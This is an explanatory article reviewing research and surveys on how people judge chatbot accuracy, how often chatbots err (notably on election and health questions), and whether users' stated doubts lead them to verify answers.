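# What People Believe About Chatbot Accuracy, and Whether Their Doubts Change What They Do

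## What counts as doubt, checking and reliance, and how each is measured

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, run on large language models, which generate text from patterns in very large amounts of existing text. By June 2026 about half of US adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and roughly a quarter used them daily, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections*. People ask them about symptoms, cars, homework and polling places. Most of the answers are right, but the wrong ones usually read just as smoothly.

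Many users know that chatbots make mistakes and will say so to a pollster. Since chatbots became common in late 2022, psychologists, communication scholars and computer scientists have studied whether this knowledge changes what users do with an answer. Part of their work concerns people's mental models of chatbots, meaning their working ideas of how a chatbot functions and when it will be right or wrong. Another part concerns who looks an answer up elsewhere and who simply uses it. One proposed explanation for careless use is third-person perception, the belief that a message or technology influences other people more than oneself. The studies are hard to compare because different papers use "trust" and "reliance" to mean different things. Judging whether a user is too trusting also requires knowing how often the chatbot is wrong.

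### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Developers train the model by running it over a vast body of text and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. They then train it further to produce the kinds of answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer, which turns a program that continues text into one that responds to questions. Many chatbots also run a web search and add the pages they retrieve to the text before they start answering.

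The basic step does not separate true statements from false ones. If a user asks for Marie Curie's date of birth, the right date gets nearly all the probability because the training text contains it thousands of times. If the user asks for the birth date of an obscure nineteenth-century judge, the training text may contain that date once or never, but it contains "was born on" followed by a day, month and year many times. The probability spreads over many plausible dates, and the software still picks one. The result is a fabrication, a plausible but false statement produced by a language model, which researchers usually call a hallucination. Training a model to respond "I don't know" in such cases partly works, but a grading scheme that gives credit for lucky guesses and none for abstaining encourages guessing.

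Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, say the causes of hallucinations include flawed or biased training data, limits in how models pick tokens, and a mismatch between what training optimizes and what users expect. They also cite theoretical work showing that no model can be correct on every possible input. Because that result covers all possible inputs, it doesn't set a minimum error rate for the questions people actually ask.

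Many wrong answers are not fabrications in this sense. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes chatbots that presented old figures as current or gave a rule from one of the UK's four nations as if it applied in all of them. Such errors can be harder for a user to catch than an invented court case, which a search would fail to find. A deadline that was correct last year may still appear on several web pages, so a quick search can seem to confirm it.

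### How often chatbots are wrong

Judging whether a belief about accuracy is mistaken requires a true rate to compare it with, and as of late 2026 there are several candidates. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture or naming the colors of letters in a neon sign. The tasks form 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model answered each version six times. The team used these answers to compute two scores. The first is the usual one, the chance that a single answer is right. The second is much stricter. It is the chance that a model gets all four versions in a family right four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on the first measure and averaged 85.8% on the second.

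Neither number measures how often the models err in everyday use. The team kept only tasks that at least one model on a test panel had got wrong, more than half of the tasks include an image, and the models had no search engine or other tools. Human raters working with pen and paper got 90.8% right on one version of each task, which slightly overstates their accuracy because the team had dropped every task that fewer than three of four raters solved. The best models therefore beat a single human rater even on tasks selected for being hard for models. When a study treats following a chatbot as a lapse, the answer the user would have given without the chatbot would sometimes have been wrong too.

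Kelly and colleagues also found that models tended to do worse on the types of task people did better on (rank correlation −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, while the models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found among the easiest tasks. Someone who guesses a chatbot's accuracy from how hard a question feels will therefore often guess badly, at least on material like this. Trying one question first helps little, because a model's failure on one version of a task only weakly predicted failure on the others. Wrong answers are also hard to spot by eye, because in 40% of the cases where a model failed a task, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

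Election questions are closer to ordinary use. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) announced results for the US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Before the November midterms, the firm Dewey Digital collected 151,872 answers from seven chatbots and AI search products, with questions worded as in Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or contained a factual error. This rate varied more by product than by question. Claude's voting answers were outdated or wrong one time in three, Copilot's one in four, and ChatGPT's one in ten.

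McQue (2026) covered the problem for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some of the testing used its interface for programmers, where some safeguards may not have been active. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, the nonprofit replied that it had compared that interface with the public website and found similar responses. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026), from ISD, a research institute that studies disinformation, gives rates for a different set of election prompts.

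| Source | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Easy tasks, five best models | One wrong answer on one try | 2–4% |
| Kelly and colleagues | Easy tasks, five best models | Any miss in sixteen answers | 14.2% on average |
| Gardner | All election questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Gardner | Voting logistics | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
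| Gardner | Voting logistics | Could mislead a voter, e.g. into missing a deadline | 5.9% |
| ISD | Generic election prompts in English | Inaccurate or outdated | 12% |
| ISD | Generic election prompts in English | Inaccurate, outdated, incomplete or unclear | 29% |

Much of the spread in error rates comes from differing definitions of error. ISD treated every inaccurate or outdated answer as potentially misleading, while by Gardner's figures fewer than half of the faulty voting answers were. Someone who thinks chatbots are wrong about one time in twenty and someone who thinks it is one in seven could both cite the same October sample. Any claim that the public over- or underestimates chatbots therefore has to specify the chatbot, the kind of question and the standard of error. Survey questions about "AI" in general specify none of these.

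### Doubt, checking and reliance as separate things

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the experiments on how people handle false chatbot output, focusing on chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer. It distinguishes three concepts that earlier studies often conflated. Skepticism is recognizing that a response may be inaccurate or need verification. Verification is checking the response against at least one other source. Reliance is whether the response affects the user's decision.

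A voter who asks a chatbot when registration closes may think, "that could be last year's date." That thought counts as skepticism, even before she acts on it. If she opens the county's website, she has attempted verification. The attempt succeeds if she finds the right date and notices that the chatbot's date differs, and fails if she misreads the page or finds an outdated one. The date she plans around shows whether she relied on the chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues note that a person can see that an answer needs checking and rely on it anyway, or reject an answer without finding an error in it.

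Asking the same chatbot again does not count as checking under this definition because it brings in no other source, and the Google results suggest it is a poor substitute. Roughly half of the models' shortfall on the strict sixteen-answer score came from tasks that a model got wrong on all six runs, so asking again would not have turned up the right answer to those tasks.

Stated skepticism is doubt about chatbot accuracy that a person expresses when asked. Enacted skepticism is doubt that a person acts on by checking, rejecting or changing an answer. The difference between them is the stated–enacted gap. Overreliance is following an answer that is wrong. The term describes an outcome and doesn't imply fault, since someone who sensibly follows a source that is right 97% of the time will overrely on it the other 3%. According to the International AI Safety Report of February 2026, quoted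 in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow bad automated advice either because they "overlook cues signalling errors" or because they think the system's judgment is better than their own.

Doubt also differs by source. Blanchard and colleagues call it output-based when something in the response triggers it, such as an inconsistency or a conflict with what the user already knows. They call it category-based when the user knows that a type of content, such as citations or policy details, tends to contain errors. Fabrications are plausible by definition, so they often contain little to trigger output-based doubt. Category-based doubt could catch more of them, but the review found no experiment that varied the category of content, so nobody has shown that it operates.

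People can act on a chatbot's wrong answer even when they could have checked it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot although the correct rule was elsewhere on the same website. The tribunal held the airline responsible, but its ruling did not establish whether the passenger had any doubt about the answer. Most experiments also leave doubt unmeasured. Blanchard and colleagues found that few studies measure skepticism directly. Of the eighteen studies in their table, all examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine skepticism. When people follow fewer wrong answers after an experimenter adds a warning, researchers usually infer that the warning made them doubtful, but they usually don't ask.

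### The measures

Survey researchers most often use a trust scale. Respondents rate their agreement with statements such as "I can depend on the information this chatbot gives me," typically from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the ratings. Scales are inexpensive and good for comparing groups or tracking change. But the scores have no units, so researchers can't compare a score of 5 with an error rate of 6% to tell whether trust is too high. Respondents also have to imagine what they would be using the chatbot for. A single trust item could not have captured the answer of one participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues, who reported trusting ChatGPT fully where a mistake would be harmless and "more like 70-80%" where the answer had to be correct.

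Asking people about doubt can also create it. Ryser and colleagues showed participants an example of a fabrication, and at least two who reported a sharp loss of trust seem to have lost it when they saw the example. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given now felt insecure.

Asking people to predict a chatbot's accuracy solves the problem of units. Researchers ask what percentage of its answers to a set of questions will be right, or how likely one answer is to be right, and compare the prediction with the truth. Calibration is how closely the two match. By the October figures, a user who expects nine in ten voting answers to be right is well calibrated for ChatGPT but greatly overestimates Claude. The trust literature has parallel terms, which Ryser and colleagues take from the engineering psychologists Lee and See. Overtrust is relying on a system more than its reliability justifies,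 undertrust is relying on it less than its performance justifies, and calibrated trust lies between the two. A prediction doesn't show how a person will act, since someone can predict 80% accuracy and then accept every answer.

Experimenters measure overreliance by giving participants questions with known answers, deliberately making the chatbot's response wrong on some of them, and counting how often participants submit the wrong response as their own. Shaw and Nave did this in experiments that a later section describes. Some people would have made the same mistake alone, so the count needs a baseline. Experimenters can use a control group without a chatbot, or they can collect each participant's answer before showing the advice and count only switches to the wrong response. However, committing to an answer first may make people more resistant to the advice than they would be at home.

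Researchers measure how often people check using software logs or self-reports. Logs can record whether a participant clicked a cited source or opened a search page. Outside the laboratory, researchers mostly use self-reports. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they rely on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and a 2025 index from the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users said they regularly verify. The two surveys asked different questions, and respondents could interpret "verify" differently in either one. Ryser and colleagues count comparing an answer with one's own knowledge as verification, while Blanchard and colleagues require another source. An accountant who reads a chatbot's tax answer closely and finds it sound has verified it under the first definition but only accepted it under the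 second. Logs avoid some of this ambiguity, but a click shows that a person tried to check and gives little evidence of whether they found the error.

**Sensitivity and bias.** The rate at which people follow wrong answers leaves out something important. A participant who follows 60% of the wrong answers might follow 60% of the right ones too, and so be unable to tell them apart, or might follow 95% of the right ones and be fairly discerning. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s for tasks such as reading a radar screen, separates the ability to discriminate from the general readiness to accept. The measure of sensitivity is

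d′ = z(follow | right) − z(follow | wrong)

Here "follow | right" is the share of right answers that the person follows, and "follow | wrong" is the share of wrong answers that the person follows. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A person who follows right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero.

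With invented numbers, suppose someone follows 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. Then z(0.90) = 1.28, z(0.60) = 0.25 and d′ = 1.03. The companion measure, response bias, is minus half the sum of the same two z-values:

bias = −½ [z(follow | right) + z(follow | wrong)]

For this person it is −0.77. Zero is neutral and a negative value means a lean toward accepting.

Now suppose a warning appears on the screen, and the same person follows 75% of right answers and 36% of wrong ones. Overreliance has dropped by 24 points, but d′ is still 1.03 and only the bias has changed, to −0.16. The person follows fewer answers but is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. If 5 answers in every 100 are wrong, the warning stops this person from following about one wrong answer and leads them to reject about fourteen more right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm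 a wrong answer does.

The two reasons in the International AI Safety Report roughly fit this scheme. Missing the cues in a bad answer lowers sensitivity, while taking the system's judgment to be superior shifts the bias. The formula breaks down when someone follows every wrong answer or none, because z is then infinite, so researchers have to adjust such scores first. A strong lean toward acceptance is also reasonable when nearly all answers are right, so people in an experiment where half the answers are wrong may be applying a habit that serves them well elsewhere. In the table by Blanchard and colleagues, only Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin's experiment reports sensitivity and bias as its outcome. It used a hard quiz in which fabricated answers appeared among correct ones.

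### When a doubter has no reason to check

Suppose a user believes that a chatbot is sometimes wrong, accepts its answer and checks nothing. This looks like a contradiction, but often it is not one, because checking takes time. Checking pays only if

p · d · L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would catch the error (unrelated to d′, despite the letter), L the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that a check can be expected to prevent.

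Suppose a user thinks an answer has a 5% chance of being wrong (p = 0.05), and a two-minute check would catch four errors in five. If the question is about a recipe and a wrong answer would waste 20 minutes, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.8 minutes, which is less than it takes. If the question is about a visa form and a mistake would lead to 500 minutes of phone calls and refiling, the same check saves an average of 20 minutes. Checking saves time overall only when a wrong answer would waste more than 50 minutes, so the same 5% doubt justifies checking the visa answer but not the recipe.

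In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% of participants said they deliberately adjust their trust to the situation. One participant said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases.

The other terms in the inequality matter as much as the stakes. A link to a source can cut the time a check takes to fifteen seconds, and then even the recipe is worth checking, since 0.8 is more than 0.25. Blanchard and colleagues similarly argue that cited sources make answers easier to verify and are associated with less reliance on wrong ones, whereas explanations without sources can make people follow right and wrong answers alike. The benefit depends on people opening the link. Ryser and colleagues cite experiments in which users put more trust in answers with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant.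 A general notice that chatbots make mistakes barely changes the inequality, since it raises p slightly for every answer without identifying which answers are more likely to be wrong.

Not checking can also be consistent with a user's beliefs and still be a mistake. Suppose a voter assumes an error rate of 5%, but the true rate is one in three, as it was for Claude's voting answers in October. If an error would waste 20 minutes, checking would save 5.3 minutes on average and be worth doing. The voter doesn't check because their estimate of the error rate is too low. If a user estimated the error rate accurately, the stakes were high and checking took little effort, not checking would be a real stated–enacted gap. A study that records only the absence of checking does not distinguish these cases.

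The inequality is a benchmark and doesn't require that people calculate it. It assumes that checking never leads someone to reject a right answer, and that the person checking also bears the loss from an error. The second assumption fails for a student who hands in an essay or a lawyer who files a brief. Harms such as lost votes and missed diagnoses are also hard to express in minutes. The inequality still shows what evidence to look for. If doubt governs behavior, people should check more when the stakes are higher or there are more signs of error, and less when checking takes more work.

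### Doubters and users may be different people

The usual evidence for a gap between belief and behavior is a pair of polls, one in which a majority says that chatbots are unreliable and another in which a large share of the public says it uses them. Writers conclude from these that people use chatbots they do not trust.

The share of adults who doubt chatbots and the share who use them are not enough to work out how many users have doubts. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of adults doubt chatbots, and take from Pew that 50% use them. Because the two groups add up to 110% of adults, at least 10% of adults must be in both, and as many as 50% could be. Doubters could therefore make up anywhere from a fifth of users to all of them. Among daily users, who are roughly a quarter of adults, there could be no doubters at all, since every daily user could come from the 40% without doubts. People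 who distrust chatbots could plausibly avoid them. Five of the 192 people who answered Ryser and colleagues' survey had never used a language model, and mistrust was among the reasons they gave.

Sources differ on how many people use chatbots to search for information. McQue reports, from this year's Pew data, that about 42% of chatbot users do, while States United gives about four in ten *adults*. If half of adults use chatbots, McQue's figure equals about 21% of adults, roughly half of States United's.

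Asking the same respondents both questions solves the problem of overlap but leaves others. A person can doubt chatbots in general but have good reason to accept a particular answer. Another may have strong doubts but still use a chatbot daily to draft emails, where there is little to get wrong. To establish a gap between doubt and behavior in the same person, a researcher has to record how likely that person thought a specific answer was to be wrong, whether they checked it, and what they did next. The stakes must also be high enough to make checking worthwhile. Measuring doubt without prompting a check is difficult, because asking people whether an answer might be wrong is likely to make them check it. None of the eighteen studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table is marked for both skepticism and verification.

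## What people say in surveys and interviews

Most polls on chatbots cover how much people trust them, and some cover whether people say they check the answers. In a few studies, people could explain themselves. Self-reports are better than experiments for learning what ordinary users imagine a chatbot is doing and why they accept answers from a source they say they doubt.

### What people think a chatbot is doing

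In a poll of Americans by the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, 45% thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. A language model does neither, so about two-thirds of respondents misunderstood the basic way it produces answers. The two beliefs also imply different things about when errors should occur.

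A language model can produce a precise birth date for an obscure judge whether or not the date was in its training data. Very specific answers, such as a date, a page number or a full citation, are therefore among those users have least reason to trust. Ryser and colleagues cite studies that found fabrication especially common in citations and medical content. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks answers up in a database would probably count citations among the safest things to ask for. A database can hold wrong or outdated records, but it returns nothing when it has no record, so an exact answer would be good evidence that a record exists.

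A language model nearly always answers the question the user asked, even when its answer is false. If a chatbot followed a script, somebody would have written each answer in advance and presumably read it over, so any errors would be that person's mistakes. A question outside the script would get a stock apology or a reply to some other question. Older customer-service bots often fail this way, and people who have used them may expect any failure to be obvious.

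People who picture a chatbot as a database or a script also misjudge what they can learn by repeating a question. A database or a script would return the same answer every time, so asking again would be useless. With a language model, a second answer that contradicts the first is a real warning sign, though a matching one is only weak reassurance.

People who picture a chatbot as a database are partly right if the chatbot searches the web before answering. One participant in the survey by Ryser and colleagues wrote, "I trust that the information was taken from valid Google sources." This is sometimes true, but the chatbot may not have searched, or may have misread the page it found, and the user may not notice either.

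How a person thinks chatbots work doesn't determine how much they trust them. Someone can believe that ChatGPT consults a database and also that the database is full of errors. The belief mainly affects which answers they doubt. A person who expects outdated records will be wary of answers about this year's rules but not worry about a quotation from a well-known book, even though the chatbot may have made it up.

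### How accurate people say chatbots are

In September 2024 the Associated Press and the research organization NORC published a poll of Americans about AI and election information. It found that 8% thought chatbot results were always or often factual (Fortune, 2024), and 12% thought the same of results from AI-assisted search engines (ABC News, *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*). These figures are now dated. In August 2024 only a third of US adults had ever used a chatbot, so most respondents were judging something they had never tried.

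Such ratings vary widely with experience. For YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, respondents rated their trust in AI chatbots as a source of factual information from 0 to 10. Only 14% of Britons gave a rating above the midpoint (6 or higher), about as many as for tabloid newspapers (13%) and far fewer than for Wikipedia (41%). The share was 3% among people who had never used AI and 43% among those who used it every day to find facts. At least in Britain, then, some people have doubts about chatbots and still use them daily, which separate polls of doubters and users would not establish.

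The US pattern is similar for health questions. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* reports on a survey of 5,111 adults in October 2025. Of those who often got health information from chatbots, 45% called it extremely or very accurate, compared with 13% of those who did so sometimes or rarely. A single survey can't show whether people use chatbots more because they already trust them, or come to trust them with use because most answers turn out fine.

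*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. Pew asked the 51% who do not use chatbots why they don't. Not trusting chatbots to give accurate information was a major reason for 45% of these non-users and a minor reason for another 30%. Non-users whose doubts about accuracy help keep them away therefore make up about 38% of all adults. Any count of Americans who distrust chatbots should include them, but they don't show that people rely on a source they distrust.

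In Pew's survey, 86% of chatbot users said they use chatbots to search for information. Fifty-eight percent said using chatbots makes them better informed, though most of that group chose "a little", and one in ten said it makes them less informed. Pew has published no question from this survey about how often users think the answers are right.

McQue and States United disagree about how many people search with chatbots, and the same tables show that States United was right that about four in ten *adults* do. McQue applied that figure to chatbot users, and The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* makes the same mistake. The figure is half the real share among users, so the mistake makes it look as if only a minority of them search for facts.

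In a statement quoted by The Next Web, Gottfried said that Americans may use AI but are "still highly skeptical of it". The skepticism in the published results is mostly about things other than accuracy, and a person can distrust AI companies but still expect a chatbot to get a tax deadline right. Pew found that 71% expect AI to make their personal information less secure, 63% think it is advancing too quickly and 40% expect it to affect society badly over the next 20 years. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries run by the University of Melbourne with the accounting firm KPMG. More than half (54%) were wary of trusting AI, but respondents doubted its safety, security and effects on society more than its technical ability to give helpful output.

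Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on an August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults about the short AI answers that search engines now place above their links. Of those who had seen such summaries, 53% had at least some trust in the information, including 6% who trusted it a lot, and 46% had little or none. In the same group, 72% found the summaries at least somewhat useful. Since 72% and 46% add up to 118%, at least 18% of the group found the summaries useful despite having little or no trust in them. A summary that points to the right link can be useful even to someone who doesn't believe it. These figures don't show whether those people check what they read.

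Ratings depend heavily on which quality the pollster asks about. In the October 2025 health survey, 18% of people who get health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, but 48% called it highly convenient. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 3,488 adults, conducted eight months later, that asked about helpfulness instead. Nearly everyone who used chatbots for health said they were helpful.

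| Survey | People asked | Quality rated | High rating | Low rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | Users of chatbots for health | Accurate | 18% | 23% |
| Pew Research Center, October 2025 | Users of chatbots for health | Personalized | 23% | 47% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | Users of chatbots for health | Helpful | 47% | 5% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | People who have seen AI search summaries | Useful | 20% | 28% |
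| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | People who have seen AI search summaries | Trusted | 6% | 46% |

The two health surveys defined users differently, so part of the difference may come from who answered. Some of it surely comes from the word "helpful", since people can find an answer helpful because it is quick, free and clear without ever finding out whether it was true. About four in five of the health users in the 2026 survey said they turn to chatbots to get information quickly, and about two in three because chatbots are free or cheap. A quarter of all adults said they use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. These uses are serious enough that, by the cost–benefit inequality for checking, even slight doubt should send people to another source.

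People who get news from chatbots are less sure of themselves. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in the August 2025 survey, a third of them said they generally find it difficult to tell what is true in that news, 24% said it was easy and 42% were not sure. People who answered "difficult" were doubting their own ability as well as the chatbot. About half said they at least sometimes come across news there that they think is inaccurate, and 29% weren't sure. Most of these people rarely use chatbots for news, so many were generalizing from a few occasions.

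Adults under 30 were much more likely than those 65 and older to report seeing inaccurate news (59% versus 36%). Younger adults may see more errors because they use chatbots more, or they may be better at spotting errors or quicker to suspect them. The question covers any news people *think* is inaccurate, including true stories they don't believe.

### What people say they do with the answers

Ryser and colleagues cite a figure of 66% for employees who rely on AI output unchecked, which comes from the survey by Gillespie and colleagues. The University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) summaries for Australia and New Zealand give the share of employees who "relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy" as 57% and 51% respectively, but that wording doesn't specify how often they did so. When Gillespie and colleagues break complacent use down by age, income and training, they count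 employees who answered "rarely" together with those who answered "very often". If they calculated the 66% the same way, it includes employees who rarely relied on unchecked output. In that case, the figure is decent evidence that unchecked reliance is widespread, but little evidence of how often it happens.

Other results from the same survey support this reading. Employees with AI training reported more complacent or inappropriate use than those without it (63% against 46%), and the difference remained after the team accounted for how often people use AI. Yet more of the trained employees also said they engage critically with AI most of the time or always (53% against 40%). Both results make sense if the same employee checks some AI outputs, such as a sales forecast, and accepts others, such as a meeting summary, without checking. Among students, only half said they regularly engage critically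 with AI tools and their output.

The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Employees were describing work with chatbots that are now about two years old, so the amount of checking needed may have changed.

Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked separately whether people check a chatbot's health information and whether they follow its advice, which is rare in surveys. They surveyed 297 people on Prolific, where people answer questionnaires for pay. Nearly all had used search engines to look for health information, and 63 had used chatbots. Of those 63, 12 said they cross-checked the chatbot's information and 30 said they followed its advice. The published percentages, 19.4% and 48.4%, fit a total of 62, so one person probably skipped the questions.

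With only 62 people, the estimates are rough. If these people were a random sample of health users, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 11% to 31% for cross-checking and about 36% to 61% for following. They weren't a random sample, which adds uncertainty that the intervals don't include.

Between 29% and 48% of the group followed medical advice without checking it. Subtracting one figure from the other gives only the minimum. If all 12 people who checked the advice also followed it, then 18 followed it without checking, or 29%. If none of the 12 followed it, all 30 followers did so without checking, or 48%. Anyone who checked the advice, found it wrong and didn't follow it would move the share toward 48%.

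People reported that they cross-checked information from chatbots less often than information from search engines, health websites, forums or social media, and that they also followed it less often. Checking less looks careless, while following less looks cautious, but both could come from the same behavior, since a person who finds a chatbot's suggestion unconvincing and ignores it has no need to check it. Yun and Bickmore take the lower rate of following as a sign that people are more cautious with chatbots. It may also be lower because people ask chatbots to explain things, such as a term in a hospital letter, where there is no advice to follow.

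These people rated chatbots about as highly as other sources for quality and trust, but followed their advice less often. If this survey shows a gap between what people say and what they do, it runs in the less familiar direction. Without knowing which advice was right, nobody can say whether the 30 followers or the others made the better choice.

Of the 187 participants in the survey by Ryser and colleagues who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. The 89% who said they check at least sometimes far exceeds the 27% of people in Germany who verify AI content according to the consultancy EY's 2025 index, even though about two-thirds of Ryser and colleagues' participants lived in Germany. A consultancy's poll is weak evidence, but the gap is too large to ignore. Recruitment probably explains some of it, because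 many of the participants came through a university's channels and LinkedIn. Ryser and colleagues also used a looser definition of verifying, which explains some of the gap.

### How doubters explain their use

Ryser and colleagues asked participants eleven open questions between December 2024 and January 2025. The written answers tell us more than the counts about what people are thinking when they accept a chatbot's answer. Most participants (82%) already knew that language models make things up. When asked how this had affected their trust, 49% said it was unchanged, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said it had fallen significantly.

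People whose trust stayed the same didn't necessarily have high trust. One participant wrote that they had been "very skeptical from the beginning", and someone who starts with low expectations has little trust to lose. Another described their attitude as "Great trust with a healthy degree of skepticism". On a trust scale, that person would have had to pick a number somewhere in the middle, which would look the same as indifference.

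Several participants kept using chatbots for work in which a fabrication could do little damage. One had ChatGPT shorten or rearrange texts they had written themselves, and discarded any result they didn't like. Users like this don't need an outside source because they already know what the text is supposed to say, so describing them as people who "use AI without verifying" would be misleading, even though it's accurate.

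Others compared the chatbot with the alternatives. One wrote that it "can make mistakes like a human", and another remarked that Google isn't always right either. This argument is reasonable up to a point, since a chatbot's errors are no special reason to avoid it if a friend's advice or the top search result is sometimes wrong too. But the comparison can justify too much trust in the chatbot, because a friend will often admit to not knowing, and a search result at least has a visible publisher.

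The most common safeguard outside formal checking seems to have been a feeling that something was off. "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me," one participant wrote, and another described following their gut instinct. Ryser and colleagues consider intuition a useful plausibility filter but warn that it can mislead. Among participants who had encountered fabrications themselves, 58% said they recognized them by their poor quality. This supports the warning, because a fluent paragraph with a wrong dosage would not have triggered a check, and participants could not report errors they had not noticed.

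One participant described a rule close to the inequality for when checking is worthwhile. They were more likely to verify an answer when an error would matter more, when they were less able to judge it from their own knowledge, and when it seemed less logical. The first condition corresponds to the size of the loss and the third to the chance of an error. The second also makes sense, because someone who knows the subject can catch a mistake without looking anything up.

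Some participants gave answers that are harder to defend. One wrote, "It made me a bit suspicious, but I still don't use ChatGPT any less," and did not mention checking more. Another blamed users' wish for convenience, writing "because we are simply too lazy". Others had no doubts. When asked why they did not verify, one said they had thought ChatGPT was reputable. Only 3% of participants gave any explicit reason for not checking, which suggests that many people never made a decision about whether to check.

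Participants were most clearly inconsistent about summaries. Some said they always verify a chatbot's output but admitted elsewhere that they accept its summaries uncritically. They may not think of a summary as a factual claim, because the facts seem to come from the document and the chatbot seems only to shorten it. But chatbots can also add or distort things when they summarize. Checking a summary also means reading the original, which people ask for a summary to avoid. One participant realized that summaries could contain fabrications only after seeing the example of a fabrication in the questionnaire, and wrote that their trust had fallen "especially because I had a lot of texts summarized".

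Users who say they doubt chatbots are a mixed group. Someone who edits their own prose with ChatGPT and someone who trusts a summary after promising to verify everything would give a pollster similar answers, but only the second acts less skeptically than they claim to. Ryser and colleagues did not set out to count how many participants were of each kind, and their sample, mostly women and mostly from Germany and Switzerland, would be a poor basis for estimating the proportions in the wider population.

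### What self-reports miss

People can only report errors they noticed. In YouGov's results, 17% of Britons who use AI for fact-finding, and 11% of those who do so daily, said they had never noticed it being incorrect or making things up. If someone asks one factual question a day and 5% of answers are wrong at random, the chance of getting no wrong answer in three months is about 1%. Even with an error rate of 2%, the chance of getting none in a full year is below one in a thousand. Real errors cluster, so a person who always asks the same sort of easy question could go a long time without a wrong answer. For most of the 11%, though, it is more likely that they got wrong answers and didn't notice. A participant in Ryser and colleagues' survey acknowledged this possibility: "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

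Among YouGov's fact-finders, 21% of those who often encountered fabrications rated their trust in chatbots at 6 or higher, compared with 35% of those who encountered them infrequently or never. People seem to lower their trust when they catch mistakes, but those who are bad at catching mistakes will keep a high opinion of the chatbot because they miss its errors. Daily fact-finders, however, reported both more fabrications and more trust than other users. Heavy users have more errors to notice, and people who are badly put off by errors presumably don't remain heavy users.

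Most people who are asked whether they check a chatbot's answers can tell that a teacher or employer would want them to say yes. If people claim to check more than they do, surveys overstate checking and understate blind reliance. Gillespie and colleagues found that over half of employees avoid revealing when they use AI at work and present its output as their own. Anonymous questionnaires remove some of the reason to hide this, but probably not all of it. Three in five employees said they had seen or heard of others using AI inappropriately, which is less embarrassing than admitting to it themselves (a section below covers how people rate others against themselves).

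Even people who answer honestly can misremember how often they check a chatbot's answers. They are unlikely to remember a ten-second glance at a linked page, or the far more common occasions when they read an answer and moved on. To say how often they verify, they have to estimate a proportion over hundreds of these occasions. Many will instead base their answer on the time they caught the chatbot inventing a source. A later section compares what people say about their AI use with logs of it.

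Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses, while Yun and Bickmore's participants had signed up to take surveys online. Random recruitment is much better for estimating what the public thinks. However, while 86% of the sampled panelists responded to Pew's June 2026 survey, the response rate was 3% when counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or dropped out along the way. Pew weights the answers to match the population by characteristics such as age and education. People who agree to join a survey panel may still treat chatbots differently from those who don't, and the margin of error of 1.8 percentage points doesn't cover that possibility.

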